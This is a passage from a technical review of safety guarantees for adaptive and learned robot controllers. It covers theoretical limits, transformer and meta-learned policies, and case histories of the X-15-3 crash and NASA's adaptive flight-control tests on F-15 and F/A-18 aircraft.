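A move to an undescribed robot tests each of these assumptions. The form of the dynamics is often the easiest to defend, because most arms consist of stiff links and rotating joints that obey standard equations. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) relies on this when it requires a known model for its safety layer. But a designer cannot write the equations without knowing how many joints the robot has and how they connect. The standard equations also leave out flexible links and motor lag. If the form is wrong, the software may discard the parameter values closest to the truth, and its error bounds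 are invalid.

Designers can set ranges for mass, inertia and friction for a known class of robots, but an unfamiliar machine may fall outside them. If a range is too narrow, the filter lets unsafe commands through without warning. A wider range restricts the robot more, because the safety margin in Lopez and colleagues' method grows with the square of the error bound. *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) presents a method that allows the unknown parameter to take any value, but no controller can hold a load whose pull exceeds the force the motors can produce.

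The theorem of Fisher and colleagues assumes that each actuator has the correct sign and a minimum strength. A damaged or miswired robot is most likely to break these assumptions, because a reversed joint has a negative λ and a locked or disconnected one has λ = 0. If the sign is wrong, a filter's correction pushes the robot towards the edge of the safe set.

Some controllers work even when the sign of the control input's effect is unknown. The classical kind, the Nussbaum controller, swings its gain between positive and negative until one sign works. *Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction* (2026) shows in simulation that a wrong first guess makes such a controller overshoot badly, although it eventually follows its target. The paper's own controller keeps the overshoot below a limit that the designer can make as small as desired,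 and it can serve as a safety filter.

*Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024) describes a related method that tolerates repeated changes of sign. It uses rapidly oscillating commands, but a policy that acts 50 times a second can produce at most 25 full oscillations a second. *Barrier Integral Control for Global Asymptotic Tracking of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2024) handles unknown directions together with limits on both the state and the command, and changes the target motion when the motors reach their limits. None of these methods can maintain a constraint that depends on moving a locked joint.

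An unknown delay is equally damaging. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² from a speed of 1 m/s stops in 0.25 metres, but a delay of 0.1 seconds raises that to 0.35 metres. A filter that allows 0.25 metres would start braking too late on every approach, even with a perfect estimate of the brakes.

The last assumption is that the robot starts in a safe state. An operator can often arrange this for a new robot, but not for a change during a run. A robot travelling at 1 m/s, 0.2 metres from an obstacle, is inside its safe set if it can brake at 4 m/s², but outside it if that falls to 2 m/s². No theorem in the table then applies, because each covers only robots that start inside the safe set. To stay safe, the robot must already be moving slowly enough for the weaker brakes when the change happens. At 0.4 m/s, it could lose half its braking, take 0.4 seconds to respond, and still stop within the 0.2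 metres.

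## How far the theorems apply to a learned policy

Most of the theorems so far concern controllers with a few adjustable parameters and an explicit rule for changing them. A robot foundation model has millions or billions of parameters and adapts by a rule that nobody wrote down. Whether a theorem still applies depends on what its proof assumes about the controller, and some proofs assume only that it chooses each command from what it has measured so far.

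### The argument that memory makes a policy adaptive

A classical adaptive controller combines a fixed rule with an estimate that changes as data arrive:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = F(θ̂ₜ, data),  uₜ = K(θ̂ₜ, xₜ)

A recurrent policy, which carries a memory h from one step to the next, has the same structure:

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, oₜ),  uₜ = π(oₜ, hₜ)

A transformer's memory is instead a window of recent observations and commands, which it processes again at each step. In both cases, recent history determines the policy's internal state. If that state serves as an estimate of the body and determines how the policy responds to the next observation, then the policy is an adaptive controller, and its estimate of a new body can be wrong, as a classical adaptive controller's can.

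The history determines the policy's internal state by construction, and it is easy to check that the policy's response depends on this memory. Experiments are needed to show whether the memory works as an estimate of the body. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for the Tuning of PI Controllers* (2022) supports the idea that it can. It describes a recurrent network that adjusts the gains of a controller for industrial processes. Plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory forms a grid, with the process's gain varying along one direction and its time constant along the other, although training never supplied either as a target. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Control of Second Order Systems* (2022) reports similar structure in a network that also retunes its controller when the process changes during a run. These plots show that the memory contains information about the process. Showing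 that the policy uses this information would require altering the memory and observing a change in the commands.

*How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (Smith, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that relies only partly on identification. The policy, a transformer, swings up and balances a pole on a cart without receiving the two masses or the pole's length. Before it acts, it sees up to 50 samples of the cart and pole moving with no force applied. Early in training, it balanced no test system after a single sample, and its success generally rose with more samples. Later in training, it balanced some systems after one sample, which can't determine three unknowns, so the researchers concluded that it had memorised a default behaviour. With 50 samples, it balanced 86% of systems like those in training, compared with 78% for a fixed controller designed for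 the average cart.

Those 50 samples take 1.25 seconds, during which the controller does nothing. That was harmless here because the pole started in the lower half of its circle. The pendulum robot described earlier could not wait that long, because its fall becomes unavoidable after 0.28 seconds.

### Four objections

Having fixed weights during use does not separate a learned policy from adaptive control, because a classical adaptive controller's adaptation gain and update formula are also fixed. In both cases the internal state changes, so a stability proof has to treat the body and the controller's state as one system.

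In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) took this view of policies that solve mazes and video games. They disturbed the environment or the policy's memory and found that trained policies returned to their previous pattern of behaviour, whereas in randomly initialised networks small disturbances grew. They began measuring after each policy had adapted to its task, so their results don't cover the adaptation window.

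Prior training is a larger difference. A policy trained on thousands of bodies starts with information about which bodies are likely, so it can choose a cautious first move. The network that tunes industrial controllers learned to treat an unfamiliar process as though it had a high gain, which keeps control moves small until more data arrive. Classical designers can also supply prior knowledge, for instance through projection or a set of possible parameters, but training can capture patterns that nobody would think to write down. This advantage holds only while the new body resembles the training bodies.

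A policy also does not need to estimate any physical parameters to succeed. *TAM* (2026) trains a transformer to correct a robot arm's torque commands, and the training objective rewards only good corrections. Many classical controllers, including the one in the earlier worked example, don't estimate physical parameters either. But a controller must still obtain enough information to choose between commands when different bodies need different ones.

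The last objection is that no linear model describes a neural network. The formulas for phase margin and tolerable delay therefore don't apply, since they assume a particular linear loop. But nonlinearity can also help the policy. In the earlier example, three different bodies produced identical data because the command was always proportional to the state. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) proves that, in a one-dimensional system with sufficiently wide-ranging noise, a controller that becomes nonlinear to stay within limits learns the dynamics without extra probing, with error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. A neural network with a similar nonlinear response could gain the same benefit, though the theorem covers only the paper's algorithm, which starts with a controller already known to be safe.

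### Limits that no training removes

Any policy, learned or not, gives the same command to two bodies that have produced exactly the same history. In the earlier example of a joint that may be reversed, no single command was safe for both bodies. Choosing at random does not help, because the chances that the command is safe for each body add up to at most 1.

With noisy data, this limit is weaker but still holds. If the two bodies are equally likely and the best possible statistical test would identify the right one 80% of the time, any policy breaks the constraint in at least 20% of cases on average. If a policy broke it less often, its choice of command could be used to identify the body more than 80% of the time, which no test can do.

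A good prior improves average performance, but if reversed joints are rare, a policy can meet a high per-run standard and still fail on every robot that has one, as in the earlier case of the rare locked joint.

Safe learning is impossible without any prior knowledge. Schiffer and Janson consider the system x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + noise. Unless the state x is zero, no command u is safe for every possible a and b, because a large enough a or b would push the next state past any limit. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) makes the same point for nonlinear systems, so it starts with a set of dynamics that the designer considers possible.

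Liu (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems*, gives an exact limit for a broad class of nonlinear systems:

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The function f is unknown and w is a bounded disturbance. The number L measures how strongly f can stretch the distance between two states in one step, apart from a fixed additive amount. If L is below a threshold Γ, which depends on the number of states d, a single feedback law keeps the state bounded for every f in the class. Otherwise, for every feedback law there is some f that drives the state to infinity, even with no disturbance. A feedback law here is any map from past states and commands to the next command, so the theorem covers a frozen transformer that takes those states as input.

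| Number of states | Threshold for L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91 |
| 2 | Between 1.4 and 2.91 |
| 100 | Above 1 and below 1.141 |
| 1,000 | Above 1 and below 1.020 |

Sampling rate affects L. The unstable part of the 0.4-metre pendulum's motion grows by a factor of 1.10 in 0.02 seconds and by 2.97 in 0.22 seconds. With one unknown state that could grow this fast, a policy that acts every 0.22 seconds would be past the threshold. Real bodies are easier to control, because mechanics excludes most of the functions in Liu's class. A policy trained on ordinary robots may also never encounter the function that would make it fail.

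The exponential lower bounds of Tsiamis and colleagues also hold for any learning method, and *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that even when noise excites every mode, a system can be easy to identify but exponentially hard to learn to stabilise. These bounds concern the worst systems in a class, so a prior can avoid them when those systems are rare. But the random-matrix result of Chen and Hazan applies to most draws from a known distribution, so training on that distribution would not let a policy avoid it.

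### Planning with a belief about the body

An ideal policy would use both its prior and the value of future data. The formal setting for this is the Bayes-adaptive decision process. It adds to the robot's state x a belief b(φ), the probability of each possible body φ given the history so far. After a command u leads to a new state x′, Bayes' rule updates the belief:

b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) · P(x′ | x, u, φ)

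The best achievable total reward from state x with belief b then satisfies

V(x, b) = max over u of E[ reward + γV(x′, b′) ],

where γ discounts later rewards. Because the command also affects the next belief, this is Feldbaum's dual control in the language of decision theory.

A two-step version of the earlier one-step example shows the difference. The next state is x + bu, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The state starts at 1, and the goal is to minimize the sum of the next two squared states. A controller that looks only one step ahead issues u = 0 twice, for a total of 2. Issuing u = 0.1 first moves the state to 1.1 or 0.9. The new state reveals b, so the next command can bring the state to 0. The total then averages 1.01, all of it from the first step.

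If we add a safety limit of 1.05, the probe breaks it half the time, but the expected cost remains 1.01. A smaller probe would be safe here, but with noisy measurements it might reveal nothing. A policy can therefore be optimal in this setting and still violate a safety constraint to learn.

A method that needs less computation than finding V samples a single body from the current belief and controls the robot as if that body were the true one. *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems* (2025) proves that such a method gives stable control with high probability after a period of exploration, but notes that the method may use unstable control laws during learning.

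### RL² and its learned prior

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trains a recurrent network to approximate the ideal policy. Each trial draws a new decision problem from a fixed distribution, and the network attempts it for several episodes. The network receives its observations, actions and rewards as input. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new problem begins.

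Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights to maximise total reward over the whole trial. If different problems call for different actions, the network can get more reward by using its memory to identify the problem. The distribution of training problems acts as the prior. LocoFormer, Liu and colleagues' walking policy, uses this kind of objective with simulated robots as the problems.

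On simple gambling problems, where the ideal strategy is known, the approximation is often close. In the hardest case Duan and colleagues tried, with 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, their network earned 439 points, compared with 464 for the Gittins index, a method designed to be Bayes-optimal. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index's choices, it matched that method's performance, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning, not the network's capacity.

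Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that trained and Bayes-optimal agents have similar computational structures. Their experiments used prediction and gambling tasks, which are much simpler than controlling a robot.

The prior also affects how quickly a policy can recognise an unusual body. Suppose the prior gives a reversed joint a probability of 0.1%, and each new sample is twice as likely under a reversed joint as under a normal one. The policy then needs ten samples to reach even odds, which takes 0.2 seconds at 50 samples a second. In the earlier example of a reversed joint, the error would grow about sevenfold in that time. If the prior gives the reversed joint zero probability, no amount of data can raise that probability.

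A network only approximates Bayes' rule, so it may respond usefully to a body outside its training range, but the theory does not guarantee this. *VariBAD* (2019), which also approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour, warns that on unfamiliar tasks the inference is likely to be wrong and the policy may be unable to interpret the changed belief.

### What theory exists for transformers

Recent theory has progressed furthest on identification. *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows only logarithmically can predict noisy linear systems about as accurately as least squares. It also proves that some error always remains for a class of single-layer linear transformers. The first result shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

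*LILAD* (2025) uses two transformers, one to model a system from recent data and the other to supply a Lyapunov function for that model. Its guarantee concerns the stability of the identified model, and it leaves adaptive control to future work.

Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers*, trained one transformer to imitate the optimal controllers of many linear systems. They observed no unstable runs in 9,675 simulations of 28 systems. The transformer receives a short window of states and no equations for the system. But it rescales its inputs and outputs with statistics collected beforehand for each system, and it needed fine-tuning for systems outside the training set. If a robot's body changed during a run, those statistics would be out of date.

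*Closed-Loop Certification and Near-Optimality Guarantees* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026), the team's second paper with the same main title, supplies some of the missing theory. It shows that a low training error does not guarantee stability or good control, because the policy's errors lead it into states that the optimal controller would not have visited. It also proves that the state stays inside a region if the policy's error is bounded there and the region is large enough relative to that error. The team did not calculate the constants needed to check this condition for its transformer.

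Its practical guarantee is statistical. For each system, the researchers ran 200 simulations and set a threshold at the largest excess cost over the optimal controller. They then counted how many of 1,000 new simulations exceeded it. With 95% confidence for each system, the chance that a new simulation exceeds the threshold is below 3.1%.

For 20 of the 28 systems, the threshold was less than 10% above the optimal cost. The certified cost was much higher for the balancing systems, up to 12 times the optimum for an inverted pendulum and 7 times for a Segway. The cost is a sum of squared deviations, so a bound on it also bounds the largest deviation during the run. At 12 times the optimal cost, that bound is about 3.5 times looser than at the optimum.

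This comes close to per-run survival, but under narrow conditions. The systems are linear, the sensors measure the full state without noise, and each body stays the same throughout a run of 500 steps. Physical parameters vary by at most 10%, so doubling a robot's load is well outside the range.

Two other designs obtain guarantees by adding a classical adaptive law. *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule that updates the transformer's weights while it runs. It proves that the errors eventually stay within a bound in a probabilistic sense, so they can again be large at first. *APEX* (2026) places an adaptive law between a learned policy and a commercial robot arm and proves that the arm will track the policy's command. The proof assumes that the command stays fixed, so it does not cover a policy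 that reacts to the arm's motion.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

For most learned policies, safety limits appear only as penalties in the reward. Suppose a violation subtracts 10 points and a probing motion has a 5% chance of causing one. The expected penalty is 0.5 points, so a policy that gains 1 point from the information the motion provides will make the motion.

Raising the penalty above 20 would make this motion unprofitable but would still permit one with a 4% risk. In general, a policy accepts any risk smaller than the gain divided by the penalty. A very large penalty can also discourage the motions a policy needs in order to learn about its body.

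Training that adds up rewards over several attempts can favour a policy that fails early. For example, a cautious policy might score 60 points in each of three attempts, for a total of 180. A reckless one might fall in the first and score 20, but learn enough to score 100 in each of the other two. Its total would be 220, so training would favour it. LocoFormer's objective also adds up rewards across attempts, and it discourages high torque and joint acceleration only through penalties.

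Constrained training separates safety from reward. In a constrained decision process, the designer sets a cost budget d:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

The E is an average over runs and, here, also over bodies. Suppose each step that violates a limit has a cost of 1, and the budget is 10 for a run of 1,000 steps. A policy can meet this budget by violating the limit for 10 steps in every run, perhaps the first 10 after a change of body, or by violating it throughout one run in a hundred.

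A much smaller budget does protect individual runs. If the average number of violating steps per run is at most 0.01, at least 99% of runs have no violations. This holds only for the distribution of bodies used to compute the average, and only if the trained policy meets the budget.

*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies cost budgets to policies that adapt through memory alone. Its method reduces cost as the history grows, so cost is highest early in adaptation. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user gives the network the remaining budget as an input. The network may have learned to stay within that budget, but the input does not enforce it. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) instead applies the per-run standard, requiring the whole trajectory to stay safe with probability above 1 − δ.

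### Which results carry over

The table sorts the earlier results by what they imply for a frozen policy with memory. A safety filter's guarantees can still hold for a robot running a learned policy if the filter itself meets their assumptions.

| Result | Status for a learned policy | Reason or test |
|---|---|---|
| Identical histories lead to identical commands | Binds any policy | It follows from choosing commands from the history |
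| Weak brakes or motors shrink the safe set | Binds any policy | The limit is physical |
| A state can grow before a delayed command takes effect | Binds any policy | No command can act during the delay |
| Tsiamis and colleagues' lower bounds | Bind any policy on the hardest systems in the class | A prior helps only if those systems are rare |
| Liu's threshold | Binds any policy meant to cover the whole class of functions | Real robots occupy a small part of the class |
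| Bursting after uninformative data | Suggests a failure to test for | Keep the robot still for longer than its memory, then move it sharply |
| Instability at a larger or smaller command | Suggests a failure to test for | Repeat each test at several speeds |
| Rohrs and colleagues' failure with hidden lag | Suggests a failure to test for | Add motor lag, vibration and long runs |
| Fast adaptation reduces the tolerable delay | Suggests a failure to test for | Increase the delay until control fails |
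| A wrong choice of model makes control worse | Suggests a failure to test for | Change the body several times in quick succession |
| Classical proofs that errors stay bounded or vanish | Do not apply | They require a particular update rule |
| The MIT rule's stability limit and the formula for time to failure under drift | Do not apply | The numbers come from particular update rules |
| L1 adaptive control's transient bound | Does not apply | It requires that method's predictor and filter |
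| Guarantees for adaptive barrier functions | Do not apply to the policy alone | They cover a filter placed after it |

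## What adaptive controllers did on real aircraft and robots

Several of the failures that theory gives us reason to test for have already happened in flight. An adaptive controller contributed to the fatal crash of an experimental aircraft in 1967. Almost four decades later, NASA simulated damage on a fighter aircraft to measure how well an adaptive controller could restore normal handling.

### How the X-15's controller adapted

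The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber released at an altitude of about 14 kilometres. It made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968 and reached a height of 108 kilometres. There is almost no air at that height, so moving the tail surfaces has almost no effect. During the descent, the same movement rapidly becomes more powerful as the air gets denser. This is like controlling a robot whose motors grow many times stronger within a minute or two.

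Two of the three X-15s had conventional controllers whose gains the pilot selected. The third, X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell that set its own gains. The pilot used the stick to specify a rate of rotation, which a reference model smoothed with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The MH-96 multiplied the difference between this smoothed rate and the measured rate by a gain K, and used the result to move the tail surfaces.

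A higher K makes the aircraft follow the stick more closely, until K reaches a critical value at which the loop starts to oscillate. The MH-96 was meant to keep K near this value. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct its rule from the signal

y = |filtered controller output| − k_set.

The filter passes only the frequencies at which instability is likely to appear, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. K falls when y is positive and rises when y is negative. The MH-96 therefore adjusted its gain only according to how much the loop was oscillating, without estimating the aircraft's properties.

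NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews the system's 65 flights and reports that its designers did not need accurate aerodynamic data in advance. It also reports that the aircraft's handling was unaffected when engineers added or removed wing-tip pods, fitted a distorted tail surface, or coated one side of the tail with about a centimetre of experimental material.

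Pilots rated the adaptive MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain controllers in most phases of flight. In thick air, both systems damped oscillations so well that pilots noticed no difference. In thin air, pilots preferred the MH-96, which damped the aircraft's motion earlier in the descent. Adaptation was most useful where the aircraft's response changed the most.

The MH-96 also hid changes from the pilot. It cancelled the small shifts in attitude that a pilot normally uses to notice that the landing gear has moved or the speed has dropped. Pilots generally did not notice failed electronic components either, partly because the controller's gain compensated for them.

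### When the gain was wrong

The control linkage had some play in it, so very small servo movements never reached the tail. That left no oscillation to detect, and the gain K stayed at its maximum or drifted upwards. When a larger disturbance took up the play, the loop closed with K already too high, and the pilot's controls shook. This closely resembles Anderson's burst, in which a parameter drifts while the data are uninformative and the resulting excursion then corrects it. Engineers found the problem on a ground simulator built with real control hardware. They practically eliminated the shaking by slowing the servos and making K fall faster, but in flight K still stayed above its critical value for part of the descent.

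The gain K could also be too low. Turbulence, electrical noise and sharp stick movements all produced signals that looked like instability, so K fell when the pilot needed it to be high. On one flight, electrical noise reduced the gains so much that the pilot gave up on the automatic system and fired the control thrusters by hand.

The most dangerous fault involved the tail surfaces, which could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the controller commands one full back-and-forth swing per second, the surfaces can exactly follow a swing of 4 degrees either way. When the commanded swing is 15 degrees either way, they reach only 6.5 degrees and lag by 64 degrees of phase, equivalent to a delay of 0.18 seconds. A loop that is stable for small motions can therefore become unstable for large ones, and the large oscillation then keeps the surfaces at their speed limit.

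This calculation is a simple case of describing-function analysis, which replaces a limit with a gain and a lag that depend on the size of the motion. NASA (2015) credits the method with explaining the X-15's oscillation. Jeb Orr, a Draper Laboratory engineer who worked on that analysis, warns that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed the oscillation.

On two flights before the accident, X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all of their available movement. In one case, a modest pitch command triggered this because the pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value. Large, slow signals had also saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation that should have lowered the gain, so the gain rose instead.

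### The loss of X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew X-15-3 on a high-altitude research mission. An experiment in the right wing pod used a commercial motor with a high-voltage part. The motor had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but nobody had tested it for thinner air. Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* gives the sequence of events.

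| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre begins; it exceeds its bank limits, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | Adams reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:58 | Adams takes manual control of the thrusters but leaves the MH-96 on |
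| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drives the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

The aircraft had therefore already left the spin when the controller's oscillation began. In the 24 seconds between the end of the spin and the breakup, it fell from about 36 to 20 kilometres, where the air is roughly twelve times denser. At constant speed, a tail movement would have had about twelve times the effect, and the critical gain would have dropped to about a twelfth. The oscillation prevented Adams from pulling out of the dive, and the loads rose to 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

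Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical fault started the accident and that the structural loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They also conclude that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. Adams, in their view, would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to, but the evidence indicates that he forgot.

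A display added to the confusion because it had two modes and did not clearly indicate which was in use. Adams made manual corrections for the wrong mode. According to Discover, the original accident board concluded that a single display should not serve two purposes. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* says that investigators also named vertigo as a contributing factor. Barshi and colleagues consider the vertigo explanation speculative and found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments.

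Nguyen writes that adaptive-control instability contributed to the crash, and that the crash raised serious doubts about the whole field. The instability did contribute, but this account is easy to misread because the instability came last in a chain of failures. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) similarly attributes the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures, and to their effect on the pilot's decisions.

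The accident is also weak evidence of how often adaptive controllers fail. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident that killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so a single fatal accident had about a one-in-three chance of happening to that aircraft even if the type of controller made no difference.

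### Would a modern adaptive controller have saved it?

Dydek and colleagues simulated the X-15 and the MH-96 to test this. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight, and went into a spin. The adaptive gain also entered a limit cycle, as it had in 1967.

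They then replaced the MH-96's inner loop with a modern design. It combined a fixed baseline controller for each flight condition with an adaptive term for the remaining error. The model of the damaged aircraft was

ẋ = Ax + BΛ sat(u) + d,

where Λ is the unknown effectiveness of the surfaces, 0.2 for an 80% loss, and sat(u) is the command after it reaches the actuator's limit. When a surface is at its limit, part of the tracking error comes from the limit and not from a wrong parameter. The design calculates that part and subtracts it before adapting. In the simulation the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre, and the paper concludes that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe.

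That conclusion goes well beyond what the simulation showed. The team had no flight-recorded data from the crash, and the 80% loss is an assumption that reproduces some of the events but not the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The simulation also used an ordinary feedback controller in place of Adams, so it could not include a misread display or a forgotten switch. Its description of the actuators gives a position limit of 30 degrees but no speed limit, although NASA's 1971 review traces the loss of damping and control to limits on how fast the control surfaces could move.

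The comparison shows that a modern design can handle one severe actuator fault that a reconstruction of the old design could not. It does not isolate the effect of a better adaptive law, because the new design also measured more of the aircraft's motion and added integral action. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is a later journal version of the work.

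### An F-15 with a frozen tail surface

Starting in 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with an adaptive controller and deliberately changed the aircraft in flight. In one test, software held the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces, in a fixed position. Pulling the stick then produced only half the usual pitching force, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that it caused more roll than pitch.

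The aircraft had a conventional controller and a small neural network that added a correction to its commands. The network had no hidden layers. It multiplied inputs b, such as commands and errors, by 23 weights w and added up the products for each axis. In outline, each weight changed according to

dw/dt = −G Z b,

where G is the adaptation gain and Z a signal based on the tracking error. A further term limited the growth of the weights.

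Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. The table gives their ratings for the same task with the stabilator frozen.

| Stabilator position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
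| Normal trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but in two of pilot B's tests it contributed to a pilot-induced roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it. Pilot A's rating without adaptation improved from 5 to 3 between two flights because the pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally to compensate for the fault. The pilots and the network were therefore both learning during the test, and the diagonal inputs may have affected what the network learned.

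The oscillation persisted partly because of a safeguard. To stop the network from reacting to small errors, engineers had given it dead zones 20% larger than the errors a healthy aircraft produced in simulation. The errors during the roll oscillation fell inside one of these zones, so an important roll weight stayed at −0.15. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes calculated that changing it to −0.5 would have restored a normal roll response. Another safeguard, a cap on each weight, may have limited the improvement in pitch.

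One typical run also shows why an adaptation window is hard to define. The weights jumped when the fault began, about one second into the recording. They changed again about 50 seconds in, when the pilot began tracking more aggressively, and settled about ten seconds later. Between the two changes, the aircraft seemed settled because it was moving too little to reveal the remaining error.

### What the redesign changed

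In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the choice of inputs. One input came from the conventional controller's correction for the tracking error. It usually had the same sign as Z, so the product Zb rarely changed sign and the weight kept growing in one direction. The gain k in the earlier worked example, with k̇ = γx², has the same weakness.

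Delay made this worse. The network's output reached the flight computer 0.05 to 0.06 seconds late, leaving errors that the network could not remove. These errors increased the weight, which caused oscillations and still larger errors. The oscillations could continue even after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

A proof showed that the original design's tracking error and weights would stay bounded. A steady oscillation can stay within bounds, but a pilot trying to hold formation would still rate it as a failure.

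The redesign removed the problematic input, used a single dead zone for each axis, slowed learning during large movements and made the weights decay. In a test that rolled the aircraft from side to side with the stabilator frozen, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, at least that large with the first design and 7 with the redesign. The redesign also had the best average rating for formation flying with the stabilator frozen at trim, scoring 3, compared with 4 without adaptation and 5 with the first design (lower is better).

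Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The redesign also followed a detailed study of this fault, so its success is weaker evidence about faults the engineers had not examined. The first design had already done better in a different test, where software altered the movement of the small forward wings to make the aircraft less stable and adaptation generally gave a significant improvement in pitch.

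Separate computers, as well as the limits on the weights, protected the aircraft. The network ran on a research processor, while the flight-critical computers enforced limits and ran safety monitors, so a fault in the network did not disable those checks. The equivalent for a robot is to run the policy on one computer and enforce torque and speed limits on another.

### A rocket controller on an F/A-18

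In 2013 NASA used another fighter, an F/A-18, to test an adaptive controller for its new rocket, the Space Launch System. Other software made the aircraft imitate the rocket's pitching motion and the errors expected in normal and extreme launches. The aircraft flew more than 100 trajectories this way.

The controller's design borrows from the X-15. It raises its gain when the tracking error is too large and lowers it when it detects unwanted oscillation. But its designers tied this adjustment directly to classical stability margins and added it to a complete fixed-gain controller. NASA says the purpose is to extend the range of conditions in which the fixed controller can fly the rocket safely. If the rocket matched its model perfectly, engineers could choose the best fixed gain before launch and would not need adaptation.

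This is a smaller role than the MH-96 had, and it suits a vehicle that engineers have modelled thoroughly. A robot foundation model on an undescribed body may have no fixed controller that already works, so designers cannot simply copy this arrangement.

### From aircraft to robots

The X-15 and F-15 cases show that several mechanisms from the theory occur in real machines, and robots have the conditions that produced them. In a legged robot, for example, the same motors hold up the trunk and place the feet. If a policy uses all of a knee motor's torque to correct the robot's height, none is left to stop a fall, much as the X-15's pitch control left nothing for roll.

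A torque limit or safety filter between the controller and the motors can also corrupt what a policy learns about its body. Suppose the policy commands 40 newton-metres but the motor applies only 20 because of the limit. If the policy's history records only the command, the limb will appear to have twice its real inertia. Recording the applied torque avoids this error. Dydek and colleagues subtract the effect of saturation before adapting for the same reason.

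A neural policy may not share the aircraft controllers' other faults. The MH-96 adjusted a gain for each axis, and the F-15's network changed 23 weights by a known formula. A frozen policy with memory has no such formula, and its training may have included weak motors, delays and long periods of standing still. The aircraft cases justify testing a policy under those conditions, but they do not show that it will fail.

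Robot accidents could provide more direct evidence if investigators can establish the cause. A humanoid thrashing its limbs in a video may have an unstable controller, but a failed sensor, a reversed motor or a mistaken command could produce similar motion. To tell these causes apart, investigators need synchronised records of the commands, sensor readings, motor currents and any estimate the controller made of the robot's body. Specialists had telemetry and radio transcripts from the X-15 accident, yet they were still revising their explanation 47 years later.

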